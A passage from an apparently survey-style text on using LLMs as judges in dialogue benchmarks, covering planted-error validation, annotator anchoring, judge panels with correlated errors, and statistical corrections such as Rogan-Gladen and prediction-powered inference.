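Some researchers avoid having to decide which human label is right by planting the errors themselves. *SIT-Eval* (Mussabayev, Zavertyaev et al., 2026) does this in a benchmark that checks whether AI maths tutors follow rules such as not solving the problem for the student. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 500 conversations and was told to make the tutor follow the rules in half of its replies and break them in the other half. Three human experts checked 100 of the conversations and found errors in only 0.85% of the items.

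Claude then judged the conversations and was right in 2,655 of 3,145 decisions (84.4%). Its accuracy ranged from 72% on whether the tutor adapted its explanation to 100% on a rule about emotional intelligence. It was 77% accurate on one of the most important rules for a tutor, which is not to reveal too much.

The judge was also too strict, with 2.36 false alarms for every violation it missed. That works out at about 344 false alarms and 146 missed violations. If half of the decisions involved real violations, the judge wrongly reported a violation in 22% of the cases where there was none, and missed 9% of the real ones. For a tutor that breaks the rules 10% of the time, it would then report violations about

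0.10 × 0.91 + 0.90 × 0.22 ≈ 29%

of the time. An accuracy of 84% on evenly balanced test cases can therefore go with a threefold overestimate on a good tutor, unless the researchers correct for it afterwards.

Planted errors let researchers test rare situations without waiting for them to occur, but they may be easier to spot than natural ones. In this study, the same model wrote the violations and looked for them, so a single blind spot could affect both steps. The human check reduces this risk, and using a different model to write the conversations would reduce it further.

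### Annotators who see the judge's reasoning

A human check is less useful if the annotators know the judge's verdicts. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, using DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge. Eleven crowdworkers then gave 869 pass or fail labels on the same criteria.

| Raters compared | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa |
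|---|---|---|
| Judge and annotator | 83% | 0.63 |
| One annotator and another | 79% | 0.56 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the judge is statistically indistinguishable from an additional annotator. But the annotators saw the evidence the judge gave for its decisions, which may have pulled their labels towards the judge's. It may also have raised their agreement with one another, since they all read the same argument, so the 0.56 is not an independent baseline either.

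Hida and colleagues provide some evidence of how much labels can change. Their annotators first labelled the 125 replies independently. They then reviewed the replies on which they had disagreed with the judge, with its label and explanation shown, and decided whether its label was acceptable.

| Agreement | Before seeing the judge's label | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and human majority, percent agreement | 79% | 97% |
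| Judge and human majority, Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| Among the three annotators, Fleiss' kappa | 0.35 | 0.68 |

About 22 of the 26 disagreements between the judge and the majority disappeared. Agreement among the annotators also rose, and the same effect might have raised MSI-Bench's baseline.

Anchoring probably doesn't explain the whole change. The annotators revisited only disagreements, so their agreement with the judge could hardly fall, and accepting a label as reasonable is easier than choosing it unprompted. Some may also have noticed real mistakes in their first labels. Hida and colleagues say the second round is not an independent measure of agreement. A better experiment would show the judge's evidence to a random half of the annotators and compare their labels with those of the other half. Until researchers know the size of the effect, they can avoid it by hiding the judge's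 output until the human labels are final.

### What a benchmark should report

Calderon and colleagues list what researchers should publish with their test, including the annotators' expertise and training, their agreement with one another, and the reason for the chosen ε. The other studies suggest some additions for dialogue benchmarks.

| What to report | What readers can learn from it |
|---|---|
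| How the benchmark recruited and trained its annotators, and how many rated each item | Whose standard the judge is supposed to match |
| How much of the conversation annotators saw, and whether they saw the judge's output | Whether the human labels are independent and cover the same material |
| How often annotators used each label, and how well they agreed | Whether percent agreement is misleading, and whether there is a shared standard to match |
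| The judge's exact version and prompt, the order of responses and the rule for ties | Whether others can repeat the scoring, and whether the judge is related to any tested system |
| Every judge and prompt the researchers tried | Whether the final judge passed partly by luck |
| Item agreement, system rankings and average scores, separately for each quality | Which uses of the scores the check supports |

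A judge's scores on separate criteria also need to be checked. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) examined Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which judges rate answers on several criteria and give an overall verdict. The criterion scores correlated above 0.93 with one another, so a table with a column for each criterion would mostly repeat the same information. For one judge, DeepSeek-R1-32B, the criterion scores left more than 90% of the variation in its overall verdicts unexplained. The paper also found that converting the verdicts into Elo-style ratings made the rankings look more certain than they were, so a benchmark should report the uncertainty in its rankings.

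Calderon and colleagues also encourage researchers to publish the human annotations. Readers who disagree with the choice of ε, or who need the judge for screening rather than ranking, can then repeat the check for their own purpose.

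## Correcting scores with judge panels and human-labelled samples

A judge that disagrees with human annotators may still be useful if researchers can correct its scores. They can average the scores of several judges and hope that the errors cancel out, or they can have people label a random sample of the conversations, measure the judge's errors on that sample, and adjust the overall score. Averaging is cheaper because it needs no human labels, but it does not remove errors that the judges share.

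### Mixing judges from several families

In 2024, most evaluations with an LLM judge used one large model such as GPT-4. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed using a panel of smaller models from different families instead. Across six datasets, the panel did better than a single large judge, showed less bias towards its members' own output, and cost less than a seventh as much. Averaging scores across families reduces the effect of a judge's preference for its own family. If one of three judges adds 0.3 points to its own family's scores, the panel average rises by only 0.1.

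A benchmark can remove the remaining 0.1 by excluding all judges from the candidate's family, not just the candidate itself, because judges in every family that Awuni and colleagues tested favoured other models from their own family.

Leaving out a judge when its own family is scored can distort a ranking if some judges are more lenient than others. In *Re-Search* (2026), a study in which models play a questioning game, three judges each gave their own family 0.17 to 0.33 extra points. One of them, Gemma-4-31B, also scored every player about 1.2 points higher than the other judges did. If a benchmark dropped this judge only for Gemma's own entry, that entry would lose the 0.4 points that the judge's leniency adds to every other entry's average, while family preference had added at most 0.11 points. *Re-Search* compares each model's scores under two conditions, so the leniency cancels out.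 A benchmark that publishes a ranking should first adjust for each judge's severity, using candidates that all the judges scored.

The rule can also exclude the best judge. *DialFork* (2026), a benchmark for conversational agents, used Gemma4-31B to generate its dialogues and therefore excluded it as a judge, although the model had done best on the selection tasks.

### Why nine judges can be worth two

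Averaging works well only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each judge's error has variance v, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of φ. The average of k judges then has an error variance of

(v / k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With independent judges, it would be v / k. The panel is therefore worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges, a number that can never exceed 1/φ.

| Judges on the panel | Worth if φ = 0 | Worth if φ = 0.2 | Worth if φ = 0.4 |
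|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 30 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Upper limit | None | 5 | 2.5 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated φ for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items with 100 human labels each. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote matched the human majority on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. On a set of pairwise comparisons between responses, the nine were equivalent to 2.0 independent judges, and the best judge scored 95.5%, compared with 92.7% for the panel. However, a benchmark designer would need human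 labels to know which judge is best.

Some of this correlation comes from ambiguous items, on which many raters depart from the majority label for good reasons. Kohli also drew ten human labels at random for each item. Random draws can't copy one another's mistakes, yet by the same formula the ten labels counted as only 4.0 to 5.8 votes. The judges counted as only about half as many votes as the people, so ambiguity doesn't explain all of the correlation.

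Choosing judges from different developers helped little. The average correlation was 0.44 for judges in the same family and 0.39 for judges in different families, and the highest was 0.60, between Claude and Gemini. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models, so a panel of the best judges may share many errors. Adding a different kind of judge may not help either, since LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a typed decision model in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026).

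Larger panels have the same problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth about two votes on the same kind of task. The panel's vote shares were about as close to the full distribution of human opinion as those of two to four randomly chosen people. Starting from the five or seven most accurate judges, they replaced up to two strong but redundant members with weaker ones. This increased the panel's diversity by 25% to 56%, by their measure, and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, but choosing the replacements required human labels.

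Weighting the votes doesn't solve the problem either. The methods that Kohli considered stable closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of nine independent judges. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) similarly found that simple ways of combining judges often capture most of the useful signal, and that complex ones need enough human labels to fit and check them.

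Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which means the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system seemed significantly better only because the analysis treated the judges' errors as independent.

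### When a panel is good enough

The formula covers errors that vary from item to item, but averaging doesn't reduce a constant bias that all the judges share. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) averaged scores from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models, and the average was consistently stricter than panels of medical experts. The researchers then calibrated the average using 300 expert scores. In the study by Feng and colleagues, a panel of three judges ranked the clinical tools less accurately than two of its members did individually.

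Panels can do well on conversations when the criteria are clear. *DistressBench* (2026) tests how chatbots support people in crisis. Three clinicians labelled replies from 75 tasks on specific criteria, and 455 panels of three LLM judges were compared with those labels. Average kappa was 0.73 between the best panel and individual clinicians, and 0.64 between clinicians. As with GPT-4 on MT-Bench, this doesn't make the panel a better rater than the people. Kappa was still 0.73 on tasks not used to select the panel, so luck in choosing among so many panels explains little of the result. A second panel, with no judges in common with the first, ranked the chatbots almost identically (a correlation of 0.996). This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of judges, but the comparison wouldn't reveal a bias that all the judges share.

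### Correcting for a judge's error rates

Human labels can reveal errors that a whole panel shares. Suppose a judge passes or fails each conversation. Its sensitivity is the share of truly good conversations that it passes, and its specificity is the share of truly bad ones that it fails. If the true pass rate is θ, the judge's pass rate is

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

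θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passes 62% of conversations, the corrected pass rate is (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.60.

The raw score is only two points off here, but the error depends on the system's true rate. With the same judge, a system with a true rate of 20% would get a raw score of 34%, and one with a true rate of 90% would get 83%. A judge like this raises the scores of weak systems, lowers those of strong ones, and shrinks every difference between systems to 70% of its true size.

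Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested the correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, using Chatbot Arena votes for six models from 2023. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of responses as the voters. In each of 100 repetitions, the team estimated the judge's error rates from a random 10% of the pairs and win rates from the other 90%. The judge's raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% confidence intervals contained the voters' win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

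The intervals are wide because the correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which magnifies any error in the estimated rates. Using the same number of human labels directly, without a judge, might give a more precise estimate. For a system that wins half its comparisons, the correction beats direct labelling only if the judge is right at least 85% of the time on both wins and losses. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Arena votes was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on AlpacaEval.

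### Calibrating each system separately

A single set of error rates for a judge can't be applied to every system if the judge makes different errors on different systems, as it would with self-preference. Suppose Systems A and B both have a true pass rate of 60%, and B is the judge's own model. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.8 for A and only 0.6 for B because it passes more of its own model's failures.

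| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Judge's raw pass rate | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Corrected with the average of both specificities | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Corrected with each system's own error rates | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The raw scores give system B an undeserved lead of 8 points over system A. Correcting both systems with A's error rates increases that lead to 11 points, and averaging their specificities increases it to 13. Only calibrating each system separately removes the undeserved lead.

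*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case with real data. Mistral Large judged the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, gave to biology exam questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
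| Separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction gives an estimate that looks precise but is wrong by almost 38 points. Separate correction avoids this false precision, but its result is almost uninformative because the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1 was only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Fiedler recommends publishing this number for each system and the difference between systems, both with confidence intervals. The case involves exam questions and an unusually poor judge, so errors this large may be rare in dialogue benchmarks. But the check requires some labels for each system, so sharing a correction saves less labelling than intended.

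### Prediction-powered inference

Another method skips the error rates and estimates the judge's average error directly. For any item, the human label equals the judge's score plus the gap between them, so

average human label = average judge score + average (human label − judge score).

An LLM judge can score thousands of conversations cheaply, which gives a precise estimate of its average score. People label a small random sample of these conversations to estimate how far the judge's scores are, on average, above or below human scores. Subtracting that difference from the judge's average corrects it. This method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI), and it also works for scores on a scale.

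Suppose a benchmark has 2,200 conversations with one chatbot, and clinicians label a random 200. The judge passes 62% of the other 2,000. In the labelled sample, the clinicians pass 12 conversations that the judge fails, and fail 16 that it passes. The clinicians' pass rate minus the judge's is therefore (12 − 16) / 200 = −0.02, so the corrected pass rate is 0.62 − 0.02 = 0.60.

With N unlabelled and n labelled conversations, the variance of the estimate is

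Var(judge) / N + Var(human − judge) / n.

In the example, the variance is 0.2356 / 2,000 + 0.1396 / 200 = 0.00082, which gives a 95% interval of ±5.6 points. The clinicians' 200 labels alone would give ±6.8 points. Increasing N shrinks only the first term, which is already small, so running the judge on another million conversations would barely help.

If the judge rarely agrees with people, the gap varies more than the human labels do, and PPI is worse than ignoring the judge. A refinement called PPI++ prevents this by giving the judge a weight λ:

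score = human average on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled items − judge's average on the labelled sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The best value depends on how well the judge predicts the human labels, and in this example it is about 0.7 when N is very large.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that, for yes-or-no labels in large samples, PPI has lower variance than the error-rate correction. The table applies their formulas to the judge in the example, assuming unlimited judge verdicts and a random sample of human labels.

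| Method | Human labels needed for ±5 points |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 369 |
| Error-rate correction | 370 |
| PPI | 215 |
| PPI++ | 185 |

The error-rate correction therefore saves nothing here, even with a judge that agrees with people 86% of the time. Its advantage is that the labelled conversations needn't have the same pass rate as the rest. Suppose the labels come from an older test on which only 30% of conversations were good. The average gap there would be −0.11, so PPI would wrongly correct 62% to 51%. The error-rate method would still give 60%, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same on both tests. For PPI, researchers should draw the sample at random from the conversations they are scoring.

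PPI normally uses labels for the system under test, so it corrects for self-preference automatically. For System B above, the average gap would be −0.10, which brings its 70% back to 60%. On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI++ correctly showed Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that narrowly excluded the true lead of 4.8.

### How many labels a judge can save

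Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on these savings for yes-or-no scores. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels, no unbiased method of combining them can stretch the human labels by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²).

At a correlation of 0.7, 100 human labels combined with judge scores can give as precise an estimate as at most 196 human labels alone. At 0.9, the limit is 526. Dorner and colleagues showed that the squared correlation, ρ², is at most 0.5 whenever the judge's agreement with the human labels is no higher than the tested system's own score, so the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels. This condition is likely to hold for new models that are better at a task than the model judging them.

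The proof's condition fits exams better than win rates. A chatbot that wins half its comparisons scores 50%, and most judges agree with people more often than that, so the proof's twofold limit on savings doesn't apply. The savings may still be about twofold in practice. For that chatbot, if a judge matches people on 85% of both wins and losses, ρ is 0.7 and the savings factor is 1.96. When Dorner and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the human votes on MT-Bench, the factor was below two for all six models.

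A judge that often agrees with human labels doesn't necessarily reduce the number of labels researchers need. Suppose 95% of replies are safe and a judge marks a random 95% of all replies as safe. It agrees with the human labels 90.5% of the time and gets the overall rate right, but its verdicts have zero correlation with those labels. To confirm that the rate is right, researchers would have to label as many replies as they would without a judge.

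### Trials on conversations

Apart from Lee's test on Arena votes, these corrections have only recently been tried on conversations. *DIAL* (2026) combined up to 21 judges with small numbers of human votes on Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM. Very few human votes often can't produce a ranking on their own, because the Bradley-Terry model gives infinite strength to a system that has won every comparison. Adding the judges' consensus solved this problem and predicted held-out human votes well, and the gains didn't require all 21 judges. Letting the human votes update the consensus helped more when fewer judge verdicts were available. An estimate that starts from a consensus may keep the judges' shared bias until enough human votes outweigh it.

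*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) applied PPI separately to each combination of task, model and setup. It corrected scores from a program that extracts answers from conversations, not from an LLM judge, but the calculation is the same. Live leaderboards are harder to correct because they often use earlier votes to choose which models to compare, while most versions of PPI assume a fixed sampling plan. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to this case.

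### The corrected score follows the annotator pool

All these methods move a score towards the one the chosen annotator pool would have given, so the corrected score includes that pool's biases. Suppose crowdworkers would pass 75% of a chatbot's conversations and physicians 60%. Whatever the judge's raw score, a score corrected with crowdworkers' labels will approach 75%, and one corrected with physicians' labels will approach 60%. More labels from the same pool narrow the confidence interval but don't remove the pool's biases.

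The choice of annotator pool could matter for endorsement, for example, since Chi's lay and trained raters often disagreed about it. A correction based on ratings from Feng's physicians would carry their apparent preference for longer answers into the scores. If annotators saw the judge's verdicts before labelling, the measured gap between their labels and the judge's could also be too small.

Benchmark designers can publish a separate corrected score for each group the benchmark serves. They can also treat crowdworkers as the cheap, biased raters and correct their labels using a smaller sample of specialists' labels. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit applies to crowdworkers too, so the savings again depend on how well crowdworkers' labels predict specialists' labels.

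### How many specialist labels to collect

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives a rule for planning how many human ratings to collect. If a study would need n* human ratings without a judge, it needs at least n* × (1 − ρ²) with one, however many conversations the judge scores. Here ρ is the correlation between judge and human ratings. In Kim's example, ρ² is 0.7, and 65 human ratings plus 2,000 judge ratings replace 200 human ratings. For a system that wins half its comparisons, a ρ² of 0.7 requires a judge that agrees with people about 92% of the time.

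Researchers can get by with slightly fewer human labels if they collect more of them where the judge predicts human ratings poorly. Kim considers 1,000 ratings, half on a quality where ρ² is 0.8 and half on one where it is 0.3. Matching the precision of 200 human ratings takes 33 labels on the first quality and 61 on the second, for a total of 94, compared with about 101 if the labels are split evenly. Researchers need a pilot study to estimate ρ², and a small pilot may overestimate it.

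The number of specialists who should rate each conversation depends on the purpose. *MedConsultBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical consultations, had two clinicians label each of 200 items and a third settle major disagreements. This design is suited to checking the judge's individual verdicts. To correct an average score, it is better to spread the ratings over more conversations. If physicians disagree as often as they did on HealthBench, one physician rating each of 300 replies would give a 95% interval of ±4.8 points, while three physicians rating each of 100 replies would give ±6.4 points.

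These numbers apply to one chatbot. With the judge in the earlier example, PPI++ needs about 185 labels per chatbot for ±5 points, so ten chatbots need about 1,850. The difference between two chatbots' scores then has an interval of about ±7 points. Narrowing it to ±2 would take about 2,300 labels per chatbot, although having specialists rate both chatbots on the same prompts should reduce this. A few hundred specialist labels can therefore show whether a chatbot is well above a pass mark, but they usually can't show which of two chatbots with similar scores is better.
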